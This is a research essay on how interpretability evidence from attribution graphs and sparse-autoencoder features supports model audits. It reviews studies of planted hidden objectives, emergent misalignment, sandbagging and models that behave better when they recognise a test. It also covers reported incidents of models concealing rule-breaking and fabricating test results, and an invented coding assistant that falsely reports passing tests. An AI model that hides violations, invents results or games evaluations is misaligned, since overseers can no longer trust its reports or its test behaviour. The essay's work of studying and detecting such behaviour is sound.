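Ameisen and colleagues use an attribution graph to propose mechanisms, not as a finished explanation, and test their proposals by perturbing the original model. A transcoder may have tens of millions of features, and a graph reduces them to a short list with specific predictions, so a wrong prediction leads to just one failed experiment.

This defence is reasonable if the experiments could have failed. For 36 + 59, the graph has separate paths for the sum's final digit and its approximate size. Suppressing the features for the final 6 changed the model's answer from 95 to 98, as though it had added 9 to 9 while keeping the tens digit. By the same logic, suppressing the features for the final 9 should have given 92, but it gave 91. The experiment supported the claim that the two paths are separate, but not a precise account of how they combine. In most case studies,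 Ameisen and colleagues also perturbed whole supernodes, often reversing their activations instead of setting them to zero, and reported the range of layers with the largest effect. Such tests can confirm the direction of an effect, but the graph's edges imply much finer predictions.

Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, show how a stricter causal definition of planning can limit the conclusions drawn from a graph. They require an internal representation that causes the model both to produce the planned word and to prepare a suitable context for it. They argue that finding a future word in a model's activations is not enough to show planning, because a model that always counts 0, 2, 4, 6 has predictable future outputs without planning them.

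Researchers tested Qwen-3 models with up to 14 billion parameters on prompts such as "Someone who handles financial records is", where the model must choose "an" if it will say "accountant" next. The circuit graphs contained features for "accountant" before the article appeared. Ablating such features made a correct "an" less likely, and multiplying their activations by five made "an" more likely where the model had failed to choose it. Multiplying the activations of random features did not help. The effects became much weaker when the researchers froze all other features, so the planning features work largely through intermediate ones, as the graph predicted. The interventions had little effect where "a" was correct, perhaps because "a" is the model's default.

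Rhyming couplets gave a different result. The graphs showed rhyme features at the end of the first line influencing the last word of the second, which looks like planning. In the larger models, replacing those features with ones for another rhyme produced the new rhyme in up to about 40% of cases. To test whether the model had also written the rest of the line to suit the new rhyme, Hanna and Ameisen removed the last word from both the new line and the original, then steered the model towards the new rhyme in each. The model produced that rhyme about equally often from both lines. The rhyme features influenced the final word, but there was little sign that the model had built the line to lead up to it.

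## How have model audits used correlational evidence about features?

Published audits that check models for hidden objectives, unsafe dispositions or awareness of being tested have made little use of feature families, modules or circuits. Anthropic experimented with attribution graphs in its 2026 audit of Claude Opus 4.6, but most audit evidence concerns single features, which researchers usually find by comparing activations between two versions of a model. Researchers have sometimes then changed these features and measured the effect, and sometimes relied on the activations alone.

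### A planted objective

In March 2025 Anthropic published an exercise in which its researchers trained a model to do whatever it predicted reward models, which score a language model's answers during training, would rate highly. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing this objective. Three found it, using SAE features, behavioural tests and searches of the training data. The fourth team, which had no access to the model's weights or training data, failed.

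In this exercise, teams used features as leads. If a feature that responds to discussions of reward-model errors fires when the model answers ordinary questions, a team knows what to search the training data for. The organisers had planted the objective, so they could check the teams' answers without ablating the feature. A real audit has no known answer to check against. The exercise also can't show how much the SAEs helped apart from the training data, because all three successful teams had both.

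### Persona features

Emergent misalignment occurs when fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples, such as inaccurate health information, makes a model behave badly in unrelated conversations. For *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), OpenAI researchers looked for its cause in GPT-4o. They ranked SAE features by how much their activations changed after fine-tuning, then steered with the features that had changed most and used a language model to grade the answers. Steering with every feature would have taken too much computation, so they used the correlational ranking to choose which features to test causally.

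The feature that most effectively steered the original model towards misalignment was one the researchers call the "toxic persona". This label has broader support than most. In pretraining text, the feature fires most strongly on quotations from morally questionable characters. In real chats, it fires on jailbreaks, especially those that try to give the assistant a different character. These observations show which inputs activate the feature. For evidence of its effect, the researchers also read what the model wrote when they activated it artificially.

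The activation comparison identified the feature as a candidate, and steering supported the claim that it can produce misalignment. The model's answers had already shown that it was misaligned, so neither step was needed to discover this. The repair didn't require the feature either. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* also reports that fine-tuning on a few hundred benign examples restored alignment. For reasoning models, OpenAI says that reading the chain of thought, the text a model writes while working out an answer, is already useful for understanding such behaviour. GPT-4o writes no chain of thought, so examining its features provided information that wasn't in its transcripts.

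The feature can also help predict whether a model will be misaligned. As with an alarm, this use needs only a reliable correlation.

A follow-up, OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment*, examined the 1,000 features whose activations fell most after fine-tuning. The researchers steered misaligned models towards each feature, at 0.4 times the typical length of the activation vector, and several features restored good behaviour. But when they steered the original model away from these features, many of the most effective ones had only a limited ability to make it misaligned. Strengthening a feature can therefore counteract misalignment even if losing that feature would not have caused it. Redundancy among the helpful-assistant features could also explain the result.

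Comparing a model before and after fine-tuning picks up many features that changed only because the model was trained on more text about a subject. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) uses a comparison in which these changes cancel out. For each subject, the researchers kept the 200 features with the largest increases and the 200 with the largest decreases. They then selected from these by hand, favouring features that changed in several subjects and had labels mentioning topics such as jailbreaks, deception, mockery or refusal. This selection makes the results easier to interpret, but it could exclude a feature that has a large effect and a harmless-sounding label.

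### Choosing features by attribution

OpenAI's next study found such a feature. Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025), in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, argue that the features whose activations differ most between two models may not cause the behaviour. They therefore selected features by attribution, using only the misaligned model. They collected 35 pairs of answers from a model fine-tuned on inaccurate health information. Each pair had one misaligned and one acceptable answer to the same prompt.

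For feature $i$ at token $t$ of the prompt, they estimated how much harder the answer would be to predict if the activation along the feature's decoder direction $d_i$ were set to its average:

$$\delta_{i,t}=-(g_t\cdot d_i)\,\big((a_t-\bar a)\cdot d_i\big)$$

Here $a_t$ is the activation vector, $\bar a$ is its average over many prompts, and $g_t$ is the gradient of the prediction loss for that answer. Suppose the activation along $d_i$ is 6 and its average is 1, and the slope of the loss in that direction is −0.2 for the misaligned answer and −0.05 for the acceptable one. The two estimates are $0.2\times5=1$ and $0.05\times5=0.25$. Their difference, 0.75, is the feature's score for that token. The researchers averaged these scores over tokens and pairs.

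Both answers follow the same prompt, so the prompt's activations are identical for the two. The factor of 5 in the example is therefore the same for both, and the whole difference comes from the gradient. The researchers could not have identified which features favoured the misaligned answer by comparing the prompt's activations, however large the sample.

The researchers took the 100 features with the highest attribution scores from an SAE with about two million. They steered the misaligned model away from each feature to test whether suppressing it reduced misbehaviour, and steered a separate, aligned model towards it to test whether it could produce misbehaviour. For comparison, they did the same with the 100 features whose activations differed most between the two models, and measured the typical range of effects from random features. More of the features chosen by attribution worked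 in each direction, and their average effect was larger. The same was true in a second case, with 148 pairs of answers from a model that sometimes endorsed users' beliefs when it shouldn't have.

Dupre la Tour and Mossing say this advantage is unsurprising, since attribution is designed to estimate effects. Attribution also used the researchers' sorting of the answers into good and bad, which the activation comparison lacked. An auditor can use attribution to explain a known misbehaviour, but would have nothing to attribute if the misbehaviour had never appeared in a transcript.

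The same feature came first in both cases. Steering with it increased misalignment by 53% and undesirable endorsement by 40%, more than any other feature on either list. GPT-5 described the texts that most activate the feature as long political arguments and emotionally charged public commentary, but the answers produced by steering with it as provocative, aggressive and incendiary. The researchers named it the "provocative" feature. A label based only on inputs would have hidden this effect, as with the business feature that promotes talk of war.

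The formula uses only the activation along the decoder direction, not the SAE's encoder. A feature can therefore get a high score without firing if other features with overlapping directions are active. Steering doesn't resolve this, because it adds the direction whether or not the feature fires. There is strong evidence that this direction can cause misbehaviour, but an alarm triggered by the feature firing might not catch that misbehaviour.

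### Suppressing evaluation awareness

If a model behaves well because it recognises a test, the test makes its behaviour in use look better than it is. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*, published in 2025, reports an attempt to measure this effect by changing features. In 100 invented scenarios that tempted the model to misbehave, Sonnet 4.5 never did, and more than 80% of the time it remarked that it was being tested. The transcripts therefore showed that the model recognised many tests, but not whether its good behaviour depended on that.

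The researchers trained an SAE on the model's middle layer and compared the final model with an early snapshot from post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant. On tests of misalignment, the features that had increased most included ones for fake or suspicious content, fictional content, machine-generated text, and discussions of rationalism and AI safety. On the tempting scenarios, the top ten also included features for fragments of words, JavaScript code and colons in structured data. The size of the increase did not distinguish these from features that might represent a test, so the researchers chose the four by their meaning.

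They added six features found in other ways and four *contrastive vectors*, bringing the total to 14. A contrastive vector is the difference between a model's activations on two opposed prompts, such as "The following is a fictional scenario" and the same sentence with "real" in place of "fictional". They then suppressed each of the 14 by steering in the opposite direction at every token.

| Test | Model remarks on being tested | Misaligned actions before suppression | Misaligned actions after suppression |
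|---|---|---|---|
| Tempting scenarios (100 prompts) | Over 80% | 0 | 0% to 8–9%, depending on the vector |
| Research sabotage (50 prompts) | 100% | 0 | At most a few percent |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0 | 0 |

All 14 vectors reduced remarks about testing in the tempting scenarios, but most raised the rate of misaligned actions by at most 5 percentage points, and some did not raise it at all. As a control, the researchers steered with ten random SAE features of the same length, which reduced remarks about testing by less and produced no misaligned actions. If each random feature was tested on all 100 prompts, there were no misaligned actions in 1,000 answers, so generic damage from steering is a poor explanation for a rate of 8–9%. The control is much weaker evidence against this explanation for vectors that produced one or two misaligned answers, or for the sabotage test, where the increase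 was one or a few answers out of 50.

Random features are also a weak control, because most of them have nothing to do with these prompts. The features for structured data and word fragments would have been a stronger control, since they too fire on the scenarios and had increased during training. If suppressing them had left behaviour unchanged, it would be clearer that the effect came from suppressing features that represent the idea of a test.

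The vectors might instead directly affect the model's sense of right and wrong. Anthropic considers this less likely because neither the contrastive prompts nor the texts that activate the features concern ethics. That argument is weaker for the feature labelled "Rationalism and AI safety". The feature for fake or suspicious content also promotes the word "fraud", so suppressing it might make the model less alert to wrongdoing in general. In one transcript with that feature suppressed, however, the model trained a system on user data marked "do not use" while writing that this violated the data policy, so it had evidently still recognised the violation.

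The researchers repeated the experiment in longer conversations run by an automated auditor, using 50 sets of instructions. Suppressing the feature for fake content, or the contrastive vector for fiction, increased several kinds of concerning behaviour, and the strongest effects were well outside the range for random features. The model mostly went along with harmful instructions and did not start pursuing harmful goals of its own.

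Suppression shows the effect of pushing the model away from a direction. To find out whether the features matter in undisturbed runs, the researchers went back to correlation. They took ten answers to each of the 100 tempting prompts and used the four features' activations to predict which answers would be misaligned. They used answers from the earlier snapshot because the final model gave too few that didn't mention testing for a reliable analysis. Among answers that didn't mention testing, the predictions were better than chance but weak, and weaker still when based on the prompt alone. Even this association could have a common cause, since an implausible scenario might also be less tempting.

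Anthropic's argument combines correlational and interventional evidence. The feature for fake content became more active during training, and suppressing it increases misbehaviour, so its rise probably contributed to the fall in misbehaviour. This is a reasonable inference about the direction of the effect, but it doesn't show how large the effect was. The researchers had tuned the steering strength to produce visible effects without garbling the text, and that strength may not match the change during training. Returning each feature to its level in the early snapshot would be a closer test.

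The experiment modestly changed the verdict. Sonnet 4.5 had taken no misaligned actions in 100 scenarios without suppression, but the experiment led Anthropic to conclude that awareness of testing explained some, but not all, of the model's improvement over its predecessors. Even with the most effective vector suppressed, the rate of misaligned actions stayed below the roughly 11% of the older Claude Sonnet 4. The overall judgement that Sonnet 4.5 was probably among the most trustworthy models released did not change.

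Smaller studies have tried similar steering on sandbagging, in which a model deliberately performs below its ability. Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, found that linear probes could separate test prompts from deployment prompts in Llama 3.3 70B, and that steering with SAE features related to testing partly uncovered sandbagging. *Can SAE steering reveal sandbagging* describes features that did not have the effects their labels suggested. Steering towards "best/optimal performance" or towards accuracy and truthfulness had no significant effect on measured ability at any strength. Features related to testing did restore some performance, but about as much as features for expertise or truthfulness did. The sandbagging came from an instruction in the prompt, so these results are weak evidence about models that sandbag without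 being told to.

### System cards from 2026

Anthropic ran suppression experiments again for Claude Opus 4.6 and found that suppression modestly increased the model's cooperation with misuse and with harmful instructions from operators. thezvi discusses two explanations in *Claude Opus 4.6*. The model may be more willing to assist misuse in real deployment than tests suggest. Or considering whether it is being tested may be part of how the model recognises misuse, in which case it would do the same in deployment and the tests would be accurate. Both explanations fit the suppression result, but comparing how active the suppressed representations are in tests and in real attempts at misuse would help decide between them.

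In April 2026, Anthropic tested an early version of Claude Mythos Preview by suppressing three contrastive vectors, for awareness of tests, sensitivity to monitoring, and behaving differently when observed. The researchers built control vectors in the same way from pairs of neutral sentences, such as a train arriving at a station and a train leaving it, so the controls were better matched than random SAE features. Suppression reduced remarks about testing and moderately increased misaligned behaviour, mainly cooperation with misuse. No transcript scored above 4 out of 10 for deception. Even with suppression, the misalignment rate stayed below the rates of two earlier models without it, so again the comparison between models did not reverse.

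In the same audit, Anthropic also used SAE features to interpret two incidents in which early versions of the model broke a rule and then concealed it. In one, the model had been told not to read certain records, came across the answer in them by accident, and used it without saying so. Features associated with cheating and with avoiding suspicion were active as it wrote. But the model had already discussed how to avoid looking suspicious in its visible reasoning, so a careful reader of the transcript would have reached the same conclusion. The features added the most information about an earlier step. None of the concerning features was active when the model ran the search that exposed the answer, which Anthropic took as a sign that the exposure was accidental. No one tested whether suppressing the features would stop the concealment.

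Peiris (2026) argues in *Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?* that the evidence about misbehaviour in Mythos Preview fits two hypotheses. The internal signals might be emotion-like states that influence the model's behaviour, or they might reflect the kind of situation the model is in. Peiris notes that Anthropic did not report its two main tools, emotion vectors and SAE features, together for the most important episodes, which makes the hypotheses harder to tell apart.

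By September 2026, Anthropic was relying more on tools that describe activations in words. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 uses a *natural language autoencoder*, in which one network writes a description of an activation vector and another tries to rebuild the vector from the description. A Claude-based investigator applied it to transcripts, mostly from an early snapshot, that behavioural monitoring had already flagged, and looked for places where the descriptions differed from what the model had written.

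In one transcript, the model claimed that a game strategy it had written won "decisively" in its test runs, but the descriptions of its activations stated that it had never run any tests. The model had no tools for running code in that session, which was enough to show that the claim was false. The descriptions add evidence that the model represented the claim as invented, which distinguishes fabrication from confusion. Other findings are causal claims, such as that the model had settled on a harmful action before it began reasoning about whether to take it. Testing that would require changing the early activations and checking whether the decision changed, and the analysis includes no such experiment. Anthropic judged that none of the patterns indicated a significant misalignment concern.

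Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) acknowledges, as a limitation of its risk assessment, that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) reports that in the company's November measurements for Claude Mythos 5.2, 43% of audit transcripts scored 6 or more out of 10 for this awareness, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1. A score of 6 means that descriptions of the model's activations connect its awareness of a test to a specific choice it made.

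This definition describes a cause, but the score comes from an AI judge that reads the descriptions alongside the transcript. The judge can establish that signs of awareness accompany a choice, but not that the model would have chosen differently without the awareness. cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how much the awareness changes Mythos 5.2's behaviour, or in which direction. The 43% could consist mostly of cases in which the model would have acted the same way anyway, or of cases in which it behaved well only because it recognised the test.

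## When can an auditor rely on correlational structure?

Researchers have proposed several ways to match claims about a model's internals to the evidence. They disagree about how much evidence a claim needs, and most give little thought to what an auditor wants to do with the result.

### Published proposals

Joshi and colleagues ask researchers to name the exact quantity their method measures, the interventions a claim would require, and the alternative explanations they have not ruled out. If a claim is on a higher rung of the causal ladder than the evidence, the researcher should either run the missing experiment or weaken the wording, for example from "implements" to "correlates with". This matters for generalisation because a probe or steering vector can work on the test prompts and fail on new ones, and someone who doesn't know why it works can't predict when it will fail.

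The paper also compares the wording of 185 claims from 50 papers with the methods behind them. In 53.5% of cases, a reader could take the wording to mean more than the method supported. This figure depends heavily on judgement. An AI model made the main classifications with some human checking, and when seven models repeated the work from fixed instructions, their figures ranged from 34% to 66%. An auditor would do better to avoid the word "encodes", because the instructions treat it as a counterfactual claim while the paper's own checklist gives "X encodes Y" as an example of an association.

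Lin and Liu (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, examine what must be true for a measurement to support a causal claim. For example, a patching result supports a claim about the model's normal pathway only if the patch did not activate a dormant one. A large patching effect doesn't test that assumption, so they insist that "validation is not identification". They want authors to say whether a claim is causal, name the strategy that supports it, list the assumptions, test or stress at least one, and explain how the conclusion would change if an assumption failed.

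Lin and Liu's main finding is that none of 30 papers had a section on identification assumptions. However, the coders worked only from titles, abstracts and basic details, so they could not have found such a section in the main text. In a smaller check that did cover the main text, none of ten papers had a dedicated section, although six discussed some assumptions. One person coded those ten papers, which Lin and Liu had chosen deliberately rather than at random.

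Mechanistic Validity, an online framework for judging claims about circuits and features, treats a feature's label as a hypothesis. Its *Case Study* of SAE features says a "deception" feature should fire on deceptive text but not on sarcasm or fiction. The feature should also reappear when someone retrains the dictionary, and steering with it should change how deceptive the output is. The case study calls the usual evidence circular, because researchers write a label after reading the texts that activate the feature most and then cite those texts as support. This criticism doesn't apply when researchers test the label on unseen text, as O'Neill and colleagues did, but tests on near misses such as sarcasm are rare.

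Mechanistic Validity's *Verdicts* sorts claims into five tiers:

- *Proposed* requires a clear claim, a testable prediction and at least one measurement.
- *Causally suggestive* requires an ablation that changes the behaviour more than a random control of the same size does.
- *Mechanistically supported* adds evidence that the mechanism is sufficient, specific and replicable.
- *Triangulated* requires agreement between methods with different assumptions.
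- *Validated* requires a complete account within a stated scope.

The weakest kind of evidence determines the tier, so a striking steering result can't make up for an unreliable measurement. Most SAE features are only at the first tier, and the best ones are close to the second.

The proposals disagree about what it takes to show that a component is necessary. Mechanistic Validity accepts a well-controlled ablation as evidence. Joshi and colleagues consider necessity a counterfactual claim, which also requires the researcher to specify what stays fixed. The disagreement matters less if the auditor describes the edit precisely. Rerunning a prompt with a feature set to zero shows exactly what the model would have produced under that edit, but not what it would have produced if backup components had also been held at their original values.

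A bigger difference is how much evidence each requires. Lin and Liu set no minimum, so a paper with weak evidence can comply by listing its assumptions honestly. Mechanistic Validity sets minimums, but it applies the same tiers regardless of how a claim will be used. A feature that predicted fraud perfectly would stay at "Proposed" until someone ablated it, even though an auditor could already use it to detect fraud.

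Other work connects the evidence to its use. *What's your Use Case?* divides interpretability into claims that need different kinds of evaluation. Joshi and colleagues suggest that classification, steering and editing require different degrees of certainty about which representation a researcher has found. In *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns*, Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) argue that SAEs are most useful for finding concepts nobody had specified in advance. Simple baselines have often done better than SAEs at detecting or steering towards a known concept. Erramilli's *ObserverBench* (2026) scores an internal measurement on both its accuracy and the decision it leads to.

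### A standard graded by use

The standard in the table combines these proposals, and nobody has tested it as a whole. The rule that wording should match the evidence comes from Joshi and colleagues. The use of matched controls and the requirement to state which results would refute a claim follow Mechanistic Validity. The division into five uses and the minimum evidence for each are new.

| Use | Minimum evidence | Result that would refute the claim | Wording for an audit report |
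|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing what to inspect | Co-occurrence above base rates in separate documents, repeated on new text and in a retrained dictionary | The link disappears on new text or once subject matter is held fixed. | "These features fire together more than expected. We used them to choose what to read." |
| Detecting a behaviour | Misses and false alarms on held-out inputs like those expected in use, compared with a simple baseline | Error rates exceed the agreed limit, or the baseline does as well. | "On inputs of this kind, the alarm caught *a*% of cases, and *b*% of alarms were correct." |
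| Explaining a behaviour | Interventions on each claimed link, with matched controls and new prompts | Changing the source affects the target no more than changing the controls does. | "On these prompts, changing A changed B by *x*, compared with *y* for controls." |
| Removing a behaviour | The exact edit at its intended strength, compared with no edit, with side effects measured | The behaviour continues, or the side effects exceed the agreed limit. | "This edit reduced the behaviour from *a*% to *b*%, with these side effects." |
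| Claiming absence | The whole audit's miss rate on models with planted behaviours, and its false-alarm rate on clean models | The audit misses more planted cases than the agreed limit. | "We did not find the behaviour. The same audit missed *m* of *n* planted cases." |

For any of the causal claims, the report should also list the assumptions, as Lin and Liu recommend. Before running the test, the auditor should write down which result would refute the claim. Bugaud's *A Statistical Framework for Mechanistic Claims in Neural Networks* similarly requires researchers to register a prediction in advance and test it blind. A claim can meet the minimum and still be false. In *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) warn that passing a checklist can give a false sense of rigour, and they want guidelines to be only one part of an evaluation.

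Detection does not require causal proof, but accurate detection may not be enough if staff can act on only some of the alarms. In one of Erramilli's tests, a score perfectly separated policy violations from permitted requests but was a poor guide to where to use a limited number of interventions, because it did not reflect how much harm each violation would do.

The standard rules out purely correlational evidence when the goal is explanation. Similarly, in driving safety, *Output Type Before Quality* (Priyadershi et al., 2026) reads requirements for "causal" evidence in published safety standards as requirements for interventions or counterfactuals, and acknowledges that this is an interpretation.

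Removal needs its own test because an accurate estimate of an edit's average effect can still lead to a bad choice of edit. Erramilli chose sets of attention heads to ablate in GPT-2 small, aiming to lower the model's preference for the correct name by a fixed amount on every prompt. If the target is 1 logit, one set might lower the preference by 1 on every prompt, while another lowers it by 0 on half the prompts and by 2 on the rest. Both have an average effect of 1 logit, but the second misses the target by 1 logit on every prompt.

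Erramilli therefore trained a predictor to estimate how far each edit would miss the target. At a target of 1 logit, edits chosen with the predictor had an error 18.5% smaller than edits chosen by average effect, and 10.9% smaller than making no edit. At a target of half a logit, their error was still smaller than that of edits chosen by average effect, but 46% larger than that of making no edit. An auditor who compared edits only with each other would not notice that making no edit was the best option at the smaller target.

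Claims of absence are the hardest to support. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 models to each have one of 14 hidden behaviours and not to admit to it. An AI investigator with ordinary chat access and up to ten guesses identified the behaviour in 35.5% of runs. The best additional tool, which used a second model to generate varied text for the target to continue, raised this to 58%. SAEs added little overall, but in one case the investigator used SAE features to discover a model's hidden opposition to AI regulation in 8 of 16 runs, compared with 1 of 16 without them.

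The success rate also depended on how the researchers had planted the behaviour. Averaged over all the tools, it was 51% for the easiest type of model and 22% for the hardest, so a miss rate from one type can't be assumed to apply to another. Sheshadri and colleagues note that behaviours planted by narrow fine-tuning may be easier to find than those that emerge more diffusely, so measured miss rates may be too low. Auditors also need to be tested on clean models, because an audit that accuses every model would miss nothing. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) considered in retrospect what SAEs could have contributed to its exercise and concluded that false accusations would still have been possible.

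The wording in the last row follows *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), which proposes four levels of assurance for audits of AI companies. Its sample conclusion for the lowest level gives the length of the evaluation and the type of access, and reports that the auditors found "no evidence" of a capability, not that the capability is absent. A report should also identify the model version, because an update to the model can undermine the recency and representativeness of the evidence. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) includes both among its criteria for interpretability evidence.

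### An invented example

Suppose an auditor is examining a coding assistant that sometimes reports that tests passed when it never ran them. In this invented example, feature U fires on signs that the tests could not run. Feature R, in a later layer, fires when the assistant writes that the tests passed. A co-occurrence map links U to R.

*Choosing what to inspect.* In 200,000 transcripts, U fires in 2,000, R in 4,000, and both in 600. If they were unrelated, they would fire together in about 40, so the lift is 15. But both features fire only in the 20,000 transcripts that mention tests. Within those, chance alone would produce

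$$\frac{2{,}000\times4{,}000}{20{,}000}=400$$

transcripts with both, so the lift is really 1.5. Most of the original association came from the subject matter. The rest is still far more than sampling variation would produce, and it recurs on new text and in a retrained dictionary. That is enough to justify reading the 600 transcripts.

To detect false reports, the auditor sets an alarm to sound when U and R both fire, and tries it on 10,000 new transcripts that mention tests, 100 of which contain a false report. The alarm catches 80 of the 100 and also sounds on 198 of the other 9,900, so 29% of its alarms are correct. A simple probe on the raw activations catches only 70 with the same number of false alarms. The alarm is useful if staff can check three or four transcripts for each false report they find. If false reports were ten times rarer in deployment, only about 4% of alarms would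 be correct.

*Explaining the behaviour.* The auditor takes 200 new prompts on which both features fire and the assistant makes a false report. Ablating U lowers R's activation by an average of 5%, compared with 4% for matched controls. A backup could be hiding U's influence, so the auditor also activates U on prompts where it was silent. R again responds no more than it does to the controls, so the auditor rejects the claim that U drives R. Ablating R, however, stops the false report on 90 of the 200 prompts, compared with 10 for the controls. The auditor can therefore report that R affects false reporting on these prompts, but not that U acts through R. This does not affect the alarm, which never depended on U driving R.

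To remove the behaviour, the developer proposes setting R to zero in every conversation. On 1,000 new tasks where the tests can't run, this reduces false reports from 100 to 60. On 1,000 tasks where the tests do run and pass, it reduces correct reports from 960 to 870. The edit reduces the behaviour without removing it, and it makes the assistant less likely to report real successes. The developer may still want the edit if false reports do much more harm than missing correct ones.

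*Claiming absence.* The developer retrains the assistant instead, and the auditor finds no false reports in the new version. To measure the miss rate, a colleague uses several training methods to plant false reporting in 40 copies, prepares 40 clean copies, and gives the auditor all 80 without saying which are which. The audit finds the behaviour in 30 of the 40 planted copies and wrongly reports it in 2 of the clean ones. If the auditor had put the chance of false reporting in the new version at 20% beforehand, finding nothing lowers it to

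$$\frac{0.2\times0.25}{0.2\times0.25+0.8\times0.95}\approx6\%.$$

If the audit would miss 60% of cases that arise naturally, the chance is about 14%. Even if the auditor had found all 40 planted cases, the result would be compatible with a miss rate of up to 7% at 95% confidence.

### The cost of interventions

An auditor can detect a behaviour and choose what to inspect without interventions. Explaining a behaviour requires testing only the links in the explanation, so a circuit with 40 links needs 40 sets of interventions and their controls. The auditor therefore doesn't have to test all of the billions of possible links, which would be infeasible.

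An auditor who wants to rely on a whole map can test a random sample of its links. If interventions confirm 240 of 300 sampled links, the share of real links in the map is 80%, give or take about 4.5 percentage points. This margin is practically the same for a map of ten thousand links as for a map of a billion. The sample doesn't show whether any particular link outside it is real, so the auditor should still test each link that a conclusion depends on.

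An auditor can find the strongest links by estimating every effect with gradients, then running exact interventions on the largest. Gradients are unreliable for large edits and can miss redundant routes, so the auditor should also test a random sample of links with low estimates. Screens that need less compute can work too. In Qwen2.5-7B, Erramilli ranked all 784 attention heads by how much attention they paid to the correct answer, ablated the top 32 one at a time, and kept eight. On separate prompts, ablating those eight lowered the model's preference for the correct answer much more than ablating matched heads did. This confirms that the eight matter as a group, but some of the 752 heads that Erramilli did not ablate individually might matter too.

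Planted models are probably the most expensive requirement. Sheshadri and colleagues reduced the cost by training small add-on modules for an existing model, and other auditors could reuse their published models to test a general procedure. But a miss rate measured on one model may not apply to another. *Frontier AI Auditing* gives a very rough estimate of $300,000 to $600,000 for an audit at its lowest level of assurance, so dozens of purpose-built models may be too expensive for a small audit. In that case, the auditor can report what the audit found but has no measured basis for claiming that something is absent.

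### When interventions are unreliable

Interventions can also mislead, for instance when a patch activates a dormant pathway. Mechanistic Validity recommends combining methods that fail for different reasons. Two kinds of patching don't meet this standard, because both might push the model into the same unnatural state. Combining ablation with weight analysis is better, because an auditor can examine the weights for a pathway without changing the activations.

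This objection is weaker against tests of removal. If a developer plans to deploy an edit, the auditor needs to measure that edit's effect, even if it produces activations that never occur naturally. The effect only has to hold on the inputs expected in use. Unnatural activations are a more serious problem for explanations, which are claims about how the unedited model works.

Mechanistic Validity has a separate verdict, "underdetermined", for cases where several explanations fit the evidence about equally well. An auditor should report this verdict when two interventions disagree and no further experiment can resolve the difference, and should name the competing explanations. Choosing between them by how often the features fire together would bring back the problem the interventions were meant to solve.
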